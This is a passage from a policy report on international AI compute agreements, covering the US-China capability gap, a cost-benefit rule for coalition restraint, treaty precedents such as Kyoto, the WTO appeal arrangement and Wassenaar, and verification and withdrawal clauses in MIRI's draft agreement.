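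Each laboratory that tests its models properly under a safety standard makes an accident less likely. But a criminal will pick the model with the weakest safeguards, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks. A standard that kept a new hacking ability out of the coalition's products would therefore have a real but temporary benefit, giving defenders perhaps half a year to repair their software before open-weight models catch up.

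Chip controls depend on the cooperation of states that make chips or pass them on, so it matters little if a state that only buys them stays outside. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so for now China could do little to supply other states outside the agreement. A small state that lets chips through can do more damage. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

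The training cap is the hard case, because MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel the sacrifices of every state inside it. That follows if any project that gets far enough is almost certain to end in catastrophe. If each project instead has a small, independent chance of causing one, the total risk is close to the sum of those chances. With two projects at 3 per cent each, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 5.9 per cent, so stopping one of them removes about half of the danger. People who disagree about whether a coalition should restrain itself alone often also disagree, without saying so, about how likely each project is to end in catastrophe.

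### How soon an outsider would catch up

The coalition also gains time if the state outside is behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the level of today's best models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

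Most measurements in months support the first figure. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and covers models up to December 2025, shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a gap of six and a half months for late 2026. The Decoder reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a slightly longer gap, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, an American model eight months older. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer American models, but The Decoder cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own.

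Other figures seem to show that the US lead over China has almost gone. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

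These percentages compare scores and cannot be converted into months. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the leading American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so expressing the gap as 2.7 per cent is meaningless. Bloomberg's figure compares scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on another test, where the leader has little room to increase its lead. The estimates in months are more useful to a government that wants to know how long a pause could last.

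The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because the new American rule on rented chips and better defences against distillation hurt Chinese laboratories. The forecast is weak because the article treats Barry's comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks as if it measured American and Chinese models in general.

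Computing power is much less evenly divided. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. In May 2025, Epoch AI had put China's share of the performance of large clusters at 15 per cent.

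China therefore looks like E in its chips but like B in its delay. One reason is that 10 per cent of a huge total is still a large amount. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. The 10,000-chip cluster that passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days would need half of one per cent of that.

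Distillation is another reason. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American lead would be about 13 months if Chinese laboratories could not train on American models' answers. Copying helps a follower catch up with the model it copies but hardly helps it go further. If the United States paused, Chinese developers might therefore catch up within the usual half-year and then advance more slowly than before.

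A worldwide agreement would suffer most if the United States stayed out, because the members would then hold less than 30 per cent of the compute and would start well behind the leader. If only China stayed out, they could still hold about 90 per cent.

### A rule for going on

The remaining states can compare what their restraint prevents with what it costs. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if every state races, *r*′ the risk if only the coalition restrains itself, *L* the coalition's loss in a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of restraint, such as delayed medicines and lost profits. Going on is worthwhile if

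(*r* − *r*′)*L* > *C*

Suppose the loss is 100, the cost is 1 and the risk is 10 per cent if everyone races. If the coalition's restraint lowers the risk to 8 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 2, and the four states should continue. If it lowers the risk only to 9.5 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is a reduction of one percentage point. The rule treats the coalition as a single decision-maker, so one member may still do better by leaving and benefiting from the others' restraint.

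To apply the rule to B and E, the four states need a view of where the risk comes from. If each state adds risk in proportion to its chips, the risk is 3 per cent if only B races and 1 per cent if only E races. The coalition then prevents an expected loss of 7 with B outside, or 9 with E outside, at a cost of 1.

If one project is enough to cause a catastrophe, the coalition can only delay it. Suppose B would arrive six months later than A would have, and E, which has a third of B's chips, 18 months later. Suppose also that safety research and better defences lower the risk from 10 per cent by 4 percentage points for each year of delay. The risk is then 8 per cent if B leaves and 4 per cent if E leaves.

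| Where the risk comes from | Risk if B races alone | Risk if E races alone | Should the others go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds up in proportion to chips | 3% | 1% | Yes, in both cases |
| One project is enough, but the delay makes it safer | 8% | 4% | Yes, though with little to spare if B left |
| One project is enough, and the delay changes nothing | 10% | 10% | No |

The middle row shows why the size of the lead matters. If B were only six weeks behind, the delay would lower the risk by half a point, to 9.5 per cent, and restraint would no longer be worthwhile. A three-month lead would be just enough. The US-China gap has been at least four months since 2023, so on these figures the other states could go on without China. But the result also depends on how much safety research lowers the risk during the delay, which nobody has measured. With a seven-month lead, research would have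 to lower the risk by about 1.7 points a year to make restraint worthwhile. And it reduces the risk from B's project only if B uses it, or if the coalition's defences protect people from B's mistakes.

### When restraint makes matters worse

So far the coalition has lost only the cost of restraint. It may also lose its lead, which many American officials regard as valuable in itself. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that because the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him. If restraint raises B's chance of gaining a lasting advantage by *w*, and the coalition puts the harm of that at *D*, the condition becomes

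(*r* − *r*′)*L* > *C* + *wD*

In the favourable case, the risk falls from 10 to 8 per cent, so restraint prevents a loss of 2. If restraint also raises B's chance of a lasting advantage by 20 percentage points, and the coalition puts the harm from that advantage at 10, the right-hand side is 1 + 2 = 3. The four states should then end their restraint. If they put the harm at 5, they break even. Two governments could accept the same risk estimates and still disagree because one fears B's dominance more.

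The result can also reverse if B is less careful than A. Suppose that in an open race A would finish first three times out of four, with a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, and B would finish first otherwise, with a 13 per cent chance. The overall risk is then 10 per cent. If A stops and B carries on as before, the risk rises to 13 per cent, so the coalition's restraint has made a catastrophe more likely. MIRI worries about this when only some states join, because the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones race ahead.

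But B may be careless partly because A is close behind or ahead. If B took more time over testing once A had stopped, and its risk fell to 8 per cent, A's restraint would be worthwhile again. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives some theoretical support for this. In its model, development teams skimp on safety to win, and adding teams can increase the danger. The model does not predict how a particular government would behave, and B might just as easily respond to A's stopping by going faster.

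A can limit the danger by using its lead as a reserve of time. If B is six months behind and A needs two months to restart its own training, the coalition can hold back for about four months before reassessing. If the outsider is E, which is 18 months behind, the coalition has about 16 months. Misjudging the outsider's progress by a few months could use up the whole reserve. The coalition must also tell its members in advance when it would raise the cap, or C may mistake A's preparations for cheating. Finke expects a leader with a bigger gap to also use the time to insist on better evidence that the dangers have passed before limits are relaxed.

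### Kyoto without the United States

States have gone ahead with climate treaties after a major participant stayed out or left. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for rich and formerly communist countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. The United States had produced 36 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 per cent of those emissions had ratified it.

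Australia also stayed out, leaving countries that had produced about 62 per cent of the emissions. Russia had produced 17 per cent and Japan more than 8, so either could now prevent the treaty from starting. The other parties made concessions to both in the 2001 negotiations. Russia, for example, received almost twice as much credit for its forests as the earlier terms allowed. It ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The agreement survived the American absence, but with looser limits for the countries that stayed.

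Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. When it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, its emissions were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the period ended, so Canada did not have to buy emission credits to make up the difference. No other party withdrew.

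The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, at least on paper. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 full participants complied, though nine of them had to use credits from elsewhere. Together they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the paper attributes 2.2 billion tonnes of that to "hot air", allowances that countries such as Russia and Ukraine had to spare because their economies had collapsed before the protocol existed. American emissions in 2012 were about 5 per cent above their 1990 level, although the United States had agreed to 7 per cent below it when it signed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, largely because of countries that had no limits under the protocol, above all China.

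Participation in the limits then shrank. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took no targets for 2013–2020, and the countries that did take targets produced less than 15 per cent of the world's emissions. Those targets came into legal force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

### Paris after two American exits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, which makes it easier to stay in. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The exit took effect in November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Between the announcement and the exit, about 40 more states ratified, including Russia. In the autumn of 2020, Japan and South Korea promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and China promised carbon neutrality before 2060.

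The United States left again on 27 January 2026. The other 194 parties were still members that day, but they have been less reliable in acting on the agreement. By the end of September 2025, only about a third of all the parties had submitted the new targets due that year, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. Global fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 36 billion tonnes in 2017 to a record of about 38 billion in 2025.

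The same report projected that warming this century would be limited to between 2.3 and 2.5 °C if countries fully met their targets, against 2.8 °C under existing policies. It expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1 °C of warming. The United States produces roughly 13 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so its exit made the result worse, but the other countries' cuts still add up to less warming.

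Kyoto and Paris are good evidence that the other states don't all leave an agreement when a large one does. They also suggest that those who stay will give easier terms to any member they need to keep. If B left the five-state agreement, C might ask A for a looser cap or more free computing time, and A would find it hard to refuse.

The climate analogy is weaker on what the remaining states achieve. Emitting more carbon does not bring a country closer to dominating its neighbours, and nobody fears that one more power station will cause a sudden catastrophe. An absent state also has decades to return to a climate agreement. American emissions fell by more than a tenth between 2005 and 2019, while the country's governments disagreed about treaties, mainly because gas and renewable energy replaced coal. A leading AI state outside a training cap would have little comparable reason to slow down.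 The Iran nuclear deal, which the other parties tried to preserve after the United States left in 2018, is a closer analogy for the security side of the problem.

Kyoto and Paris are therefore a fair guide to incident reporting and to safety standards for preventing accidents, where a coalition without B would keep most of the benefit. They are a much weaker guide to a cap on training, because the four states would have to rely on their lead over B and on their ability to notice when B had caught up.

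## Whether partial arrangements become permanent

If A, C, D and E keep the cap after B leaves, they will probably call their agreement temporary. Even if they mean it, they may find five years later that B can't or won't come back. Lock-in can stop an arrangement from admitting new members, tightening its terms or being replaced by something better. Nobody has run a compute coalition, so the evidence comes from trade and export controls, where some stopgaps have lasted for years.

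### How a stopgap hardens

Members may come to enjoy privileges that they would have to share if an absent partner returned. Suppose A sells its partners 60,000 advanced chips a year, so that C, D and E get 20,000 each. If B returned with a right to buy 30,000, the other three would get 10,000 each. They would be safer with B under the cap, but that gain is uncertain. Their companies would notice the missing chips at once. C, D and E might therefore keep finding reasons to postpone B's return.

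Separate equipment can make a return expensive even if everyone wants it. The coalition might require every new chip to carry a secure device that reports what the chip is doing. Cut off from A's chips, B would design its own chips without the device. If B had built 500,000 of them by the time it asked to return, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $15 billion. B would also have learned to do without A's chips, so an offer to resume sales would no longer attract it much.

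B might also gather its own partners. It could offer cheap chips to states outside the five if they adopted its standards and refused the coalition's inspectors. To return to the cap, B would then have to break its promises to those states or persuade them all to join.

A consensus rule within the coalition can keep weak terms in place. If all four members must agree to change a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, E alone can block the change. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate used earlier, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP within two years to stay equally strict, so E can weaken the agreement simply by refusing to discuss a lower cap.

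Free riding can also make outsiders harder to bring in later. In the earlier example of five equal states, a penalty slightly above 3 was enough to bring in the last outsider. But the longer it stays out, the more its companies hire and borrow for training runs that members have given up. If its loss from restraint rose from 5 to 6, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

Most of these effects would be weaker if E were the state outside, because a state with 10 per cent of the chips could hardly support its own chip industry or lead a bloc. But E's absence would also matter less to the others, so they might not try to bring it back.

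### Starting with the states that are willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. They argue that this can be a rational strategy, because starting with committed states and admitting others later can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone.

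In an invented example of one way this could work, a cap's strictness runs from 0 to 10. State A would most like 8, C 7, D 6, E 5 and B 4. Each state would rather join than stay outside as long as the cap is at most twice as strict as it would like. The founders tighten the cap step by step until one of them objects, and after that any change needs everyone's consent.

| Founders | Strictness at which they stop | Who joins later? |
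|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 | – |
| A, C, D and E | 5 | B |
| A, C and D | 6 | B and E |
| A and C | 7 | B, D and E |

All five states eventually join, whichever ones start. But B can hold the cap at 4 if it is a founder, whereas if it joins later it has to accept the existing cap and can't loosen it, because A would refuse. The consensus rule keeps strong terms in place as well as weak ones, so it matters a great deal which states set them.

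The argument fails if B is content to stay outside the agreement. Suppose B gains so much from the others' restraint that it will not accept a cap stricter than 5. If A, C and D begin at 6, they get a stricter cap, but B, the member they most needed, stays out. They would have done better to begin with E at 5. Starting small therefore suits agreements whose benefits go mainly to members.

Gilligan (2004) replied to Downs and colleagues that states do not always have to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one. They face that choice when all members must set their policies at the same level, as they would under a common cap on training. But a reporting system could have stricter requirements for A than for E, and its founders would have little reason to keep anyone out. Gilligan also pointed out that some successful agreements were broad from the start. The Montreal Protocol began with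 only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases.

Adding members can cause problems later even if the agreement started well. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises this possibility for the world trading system, which decides by consensus. In the example, B cannot loosen the cap after it joins, but it can veto the next tightening. If better algorithms weaken the cap every year, that veto is almost as useful to B as the power to loosen the cap.

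### What trade agreements did to tariffs on outsiders

Economists have argued about a similar question since the early 1990s, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade agreements were building blocks or stumbling blocks for worldwide free trade. States that open their markets to a few partners might go on to open them to everyone, or they might stop there and keep shared barriers against everyone else. Bhagwati came to fear the second outcome, and he criticized such agreements in his 2008 book *Termites in the Trading System*.

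In *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) studied ten Latin American countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001. They compiled the tariffs each country charged its trade-agreement partners and the external tariffs it charged other countries. They then tested whether a tariff cut for partners in one year predicted a cut for other countries in the next, controlling for anything that affected a whole country in a given year or one of its industries throughout the period.

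In free trade areas, whose members each set their own external tariffs, a cut of one percentage point in the tariff on partners led to a cut of almost 0.2 points in the tariff on outsiders a year later. The effect was larger where partners supplied more of the imports. In an average industry, the external tariff was 15.2 per cent and partners supplied 23 per cent of imports before the agreement. A country that removed its tariff on those partners would tend to lower its external tariff by about 3.1 points, to roughly 12 per cent.

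Two results count against the possibility that the same pattern might have arisen even without the agreements, because some industries are easier to open to everybody. If that were the explanation, tariff cuts for outsiders should have predicted later cuts for partners, but they did not. The pattern should also have appeared in customs unions, whose members are supposed to share one external tariff, but most tests on them found no significant effect.

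A likely explanation is that privileges for partners can be costly to the country that grants them. Suppose an outsider sells a machine for $100 and a partner sells the same machine for $110. With a 15 per cent tariff on the outsider alone, importers buy from the partner. The country pays $10 more for the machine and collects no tariff. If it lowers the external tariff below 10 per cent, importers go back to the cheaper supplier. In a customs union, the partner has a say in the common tariff and an interest in keeping it high enough to protect its sales.

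The United States and the European Union behaved differently. Estevadeordal and colleagues cite research by Nuno Limão and Baybars Karacaovali, who found that both cut their general tariffs less on products for which they had granted preferences. They often grant preferences in return for help with other matters, such as drug control or labour standards, and lowering the tariff for everyone would make those preferences worth less.

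In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers who studied Latin America concluded that, on this issue, supporters of worldwide trade agreements "do not seem to have much to worry about". That conclusion is too optimistic given the American and European results. *Complements or Substitutes*, a later study of Latin America, also found that the relationship varied by sector.

A compute coalition would face both pressures. A's chip makers would lose sales while B stayed outside, and they would lobby to let it back in, much as the cost of the more expensive machine pushes tariffs down. But C, D and E would receive chips and free computing time from A in return for restraint, and these benefits, like the American and European preferences, would lose value if everybody had them. The tariff evidence can't show which pressure would be stronger. The comparison is also limited because a government can lower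 a tariff by itself, but extending a compute cap to B requires B to admit inspectors.

### An appeal court without the United States

A group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members has kept a stopgap for appeals running for more than six years. A state that loses a WTO trade dispute may appeal to the Appellate Body, but that body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. The United States blocks new appointments to it, arguing that its judges exceeded their mandate. A losing state can still file an appeal that nobody will hear, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding.

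In 2020 sixteen participants, counting the European Union as one, decided to use arbitration for appeals in WTO disputes among themselves, according to *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Existing WTO rules let the parties to a dispute choose arbitration, so the group did not need American consent. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each appeal.

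Any WTO member may join the arrangement. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, it reached 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 includes each EU member state. Counting the EU as one member, the group has grown from 16 in 2020 to 35. China, the EU, Japan and Britain all belong, so it isn't the bloc of any one power.

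Members have rarely used the MPIA. By March 2026 it had settled two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) identifies them as disputes over Colombia's duties on frozen fries and China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. A report in October 2025 found that Colombia had still not complied with the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *WTO asks Bogotá to withdraw its anti-dumping duties* (2025). The head of the WTO, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success, because members have also promised not to block rulings with appeals that nobody can hear. Her argument is reasonable, but the benefit of that promise is hard to measure.

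The WTO's Appellate Body is no nearer to reopening. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, writes that dispute settlement reform was reduced to a "footnote" at the WTO's ministerial conference in March. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope that the interim arrangement will eventually serve every member.

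The stopgap has lasted, but it would be unfair to blame it for the deadlock, because the United States had stopped the appointments before the arrangement existed and could join it at any time. The participants still describe a reformed court for all members as their "priority objective" in the *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). The arrangement may have made the deadlock easier to tolerate, and so reduced the pressure on its members to offer the United States a compromise, but nobody has measured this effect.

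The interim arrangement also doesn't cover disputes with countries that haven't joined it. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. Brazil belongs to the arrangement but the United States does not, so if Brazil won, the United States could still appeal to a court that has no judges to hear the case. A, C, D and E could copy the arrangement to settle disputes about one another's data centres and let B sign at any time, but it would not bind B until B signed.

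### Export controls without Russia's consent

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a good example of a frozen agreement. Its 42 members, including Russia, coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They add items to the common list by consensus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech good enough?* reports that they could not agree on any significant additions in 2023 and 2024, and blames Russia. Proposals to control quantum computers and machines that print metal parts were not adopted. The other members can't easily expel Russia because, as the trade publication WorldECR (2024) notes, it would not vote for its own removal.

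Like-minded states adopted the blocked controls separately. In September 2024 the United States introduced a licence exception for exports of certain new technologies to countries with equivalent controls. By then, eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, had adopted or announced similar rules, and they qualified for exceptions covering 24 technologies, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. A year later the European Commission added to the EU's own control list items that Russia had blocked, including advanced computing circuits and chipmaking equipment, WorldECR (2025) reports.

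The Wassenaar Arrangement survived. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that proposals to replace it have gained little support and that members still used it to discuss controls they later adopted at home. Governments could therefore tighten controls without creating a new arrangement or ending the old one. If E refused to lower the treaty's cap, A, C and D could do the same by each adopting a stricter limit in national law, with the same wording and starting date, and leaving the treaty's cap as the minimum standard for everyone.

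Any Wassenaar member can veto the admission of new members as well as changes to the list. If China applied, all 42 members would have to agree, and a diplomat quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) said that Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan might take different views. The American licence exception depends on a country's own controls and needs no vote by the other ten. Its weakness is that Washington alone decides whose controls are good enough.

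The same choice would arise if B asked to return. Under a consensus rule, E could demand extra chips in exchange for its vote, which it could not do if B only had to pass a fixed series of inspections.

### Chip coalitions and the fear of dependence

Existing chip coalitions deal with supply and security, and none limits training. But they show how membership of one group can become an obstacle to joining another. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in June after initial opposition from France.

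In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the US State Department described signing Pax Silica as a commitment and said that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but the obvious target was the China-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has signed up to both. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a project among middle powers without China. It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter, so the draft is evidence only of what some officials wanted.

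Middle powers have reason to worry about depending on one supplier. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. This dependence is hard to escape. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Washington could restrict their supply.

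A post from the research organisation Forethought argues that middle powers need a credible alternative to American AI, and that China is the only one. On this view, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them its best models. Brookings advises against using such positions in the supply chain as leverage. It recommends instead that middle powers stay able to move their work between suppliers, and buy enough from one another to support some capacity of their own. Threatening to sell to China might bring better terms from Washington, but it would also give American officials a reason to demand exclusive membership in the first place.

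The middle powers seem unlikely to develop a completely separate set of chips and models. The EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The danger of separate equipment comes mainly from China, which is already building its own chips.

In the five-state example, C, D and E are the middle powers. If A made them choose sides, it might keep them away from B's chips, but it would also cut the ties through which B could most easily return. For example, D might share an incident channel with B or run a data centre that follows both sides' standards. A has good reason to forbid its partners to pass restricted chips to B, but much less reason to forbid them to talk to B or belong to a second organisation.

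### What would let B back in

A, C, D and E could judge their own coalition by a few features, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Feature | Predicts lock-in | Keeps the coalition open | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Every member has a veto | B has to pass a published test | Wassenaar and the American licence exception |
| Benefits of membership | They are payment that loses value when shared | Keeping B out costs the members money | Tariff studies |
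| Changes to the terms | One member can block them | Willing members can go further by themselves | Wassenaar and the parallel controls |
| Other memberships | Members must choose one group | Members may belong to several | A draft letter on Pax Silica |
| Equipment | Only the coalition's chips can prove compliance | Inspectors accept several kinds of proof | Reasoning alone |

The entry rule deserves the most attention because the founders control it completely and it is hard to change once each member has a veto to protect. B should have to pass the same test that A, C, D and E already pass. If the founders made the test easier to tempt B back, C would soon ask for the same easier test. The founders could also make special chip allocations expire on a set date unless the members renew them, so that nobody comes to think of them as permanent.

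Some of these features conflict. If three members can tighten the cap by themselves, they may make it too strict for B ever to accept, as in the example where the founders began at 6 and B would go no further than 5. The four states would then have to choose between a stricter cap now and a better chance of B's return.

An open coalition can still last for decades without the state it was meant to attract. The WTO's interim arrangement has almost every feature the table lists as keeping a coalition open, yet the United States has stayed out for more than six years. Good entry rules remove the obstacles that members create, but B also has to want what membership offers.

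## Treaty clauses that settle the response in advance

The founders of a compute agreement can also decide, before anyone is under suspicion, what will happen when a partner's compliance becomes doubtful. Default treaty law is too slow to settle this for them. A is also more likely to accept a short deadline for answering accusations while it doesn't know whether it or B will be accused first.

### MIRI's timetable

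MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) sets out a procedure for responding when a party's compliance is in doubt. Its parties form a coalition with an Executive Council and a technical body. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and the technical body organises inspections.

| Step | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|
| The suspected state acknowledges another party's concern | 36 hours |
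| It gives clarification | 5 days |
| The council decides whether to inspect | No deadline; every member must agree |
| The suspected state opens the site | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| The council finds a violation and chooses a response | No deadline; every member must agree |
| A party takes "protective actions" | On credible evidence; no vote needed |

During the 24 hours before inspectors enter, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The five days for clarification are half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting alone.

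If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for the last-resort sabotage, seizures and strikes described earlier. A state that takes protective action must publish its target, its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

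The draft also shortens arguments about intentions by presuming that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. B could not excuse a forbidden run by claiming the model was for medicine, because the technical body can grant exceptions for medical work in advance, so the dispute would be about whether the run took place.

Under another article, if the technical body decides that its methods can't show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off until they can. The state with the chips loses the use of them while the doubt lasts, which gives it a reason to make inspection easy. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including this one.

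### A suspect with a veto

Suppose A and B are the two council members. B can then vote to block an inspection of its own site, and later to block any finding that it broke the agreement. It would also have a say in who inspects it, since the accuser and the accused must both approve the team. C, D and E have no vote, so the procedure can be used against any of them whenever A and B agree.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite voting rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. No state has ever used the procedure, so a good voting rule doesn't guarantee that governments will be willing to accuse each other.

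The two superpowers would probably not both join without the veto. It matters most for a building that B never declared, but does less damage at declared sites because inspectors are already there. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns.

If B blocked an inspection, A would have more reason to suspect it of cheating. After the strange power reading in the earlier example, 80 cheats and 180 honest states remained, so the chance that B was cheating was 31 per cent. Suppose 90 per cent of the cheats would block an inspection, and 20 per cent of the honest states would do the same to protect military secrets. If B blocks one, 72 cheats and 36 honest states remain, and the chance rises to 67 per cent. On the invented costs used earlier, this would justify halting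 chip sales but not lifting the cap, let alone attacking the site.

The draft makes it hard for A to respond proportionately. B can veto joint sanctions, the mildest collective response, so A would have to choose between its own trade restrictions, which B might withstand, and protective actions, which are the most dangerous response and the hardest to block. Protective actions need no vote, and although the council reviews them afterwards, it cannot find against A without A's consent.

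The lack of a deadline for the council's decision is almost as serious. If A complains on day 10 of a 29-day run, B's clarification is due on day 15. If the council decides at once, inspectors can enter on day 16, with 13 days of training left. If the council debated for two weeks, the run would finish before inspectors could enter.

The five states could adopt the Convention's rule instead, so that an inspection goes ahead unless C, D and E all object within 12 hours. A might then use inspections to harass or spy on B. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would curb this abuse, but it would also limit honest inquiries in a country with many data centres.

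### How long to stay bound

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up or disable its larger groups of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding little precedent for this.

Finke, writing in July 2026, would let states leave sooner. His proposed agreement lasts five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to loosen the limits. Those conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

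A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Most of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined require longer notice; four months falls at the 28th percentile. Finke has in mind an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house them. Four months would let the members leave in time to stay ahead.

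If no outsider could reach the frontier, he would omit the withdrawal clause, because it would have lost its main purpose and would mostly help a member that had changed its mind about restraint. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke's own appendix shows that the Washington naval treaty let any party end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice, and Japan did so. The treaty is therefore a precedent for a long first term without an exit, but not for a permanent ban on leaving. Governments would also be less willing to sign an agreement they could never leave, and a state denied a lawful exit might cheat instead.

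A fixed term weakens deterrence near its end, which the earlier calculations left out by assuming no known last month. If the cap is certain to end in month 60, B faces no later penalty for cheating that month, and A, expecting this, has less reason to comply in month 59. The prospect of renewal restores the penalty. With the payoffs used earlier, detection within a month and a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of open-ended renewal is enough to deter B in the last month. But companies that expect no renewal could still spend the final year preparing for a burst of training, as Finke warns.

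### Breaking a rule with permission

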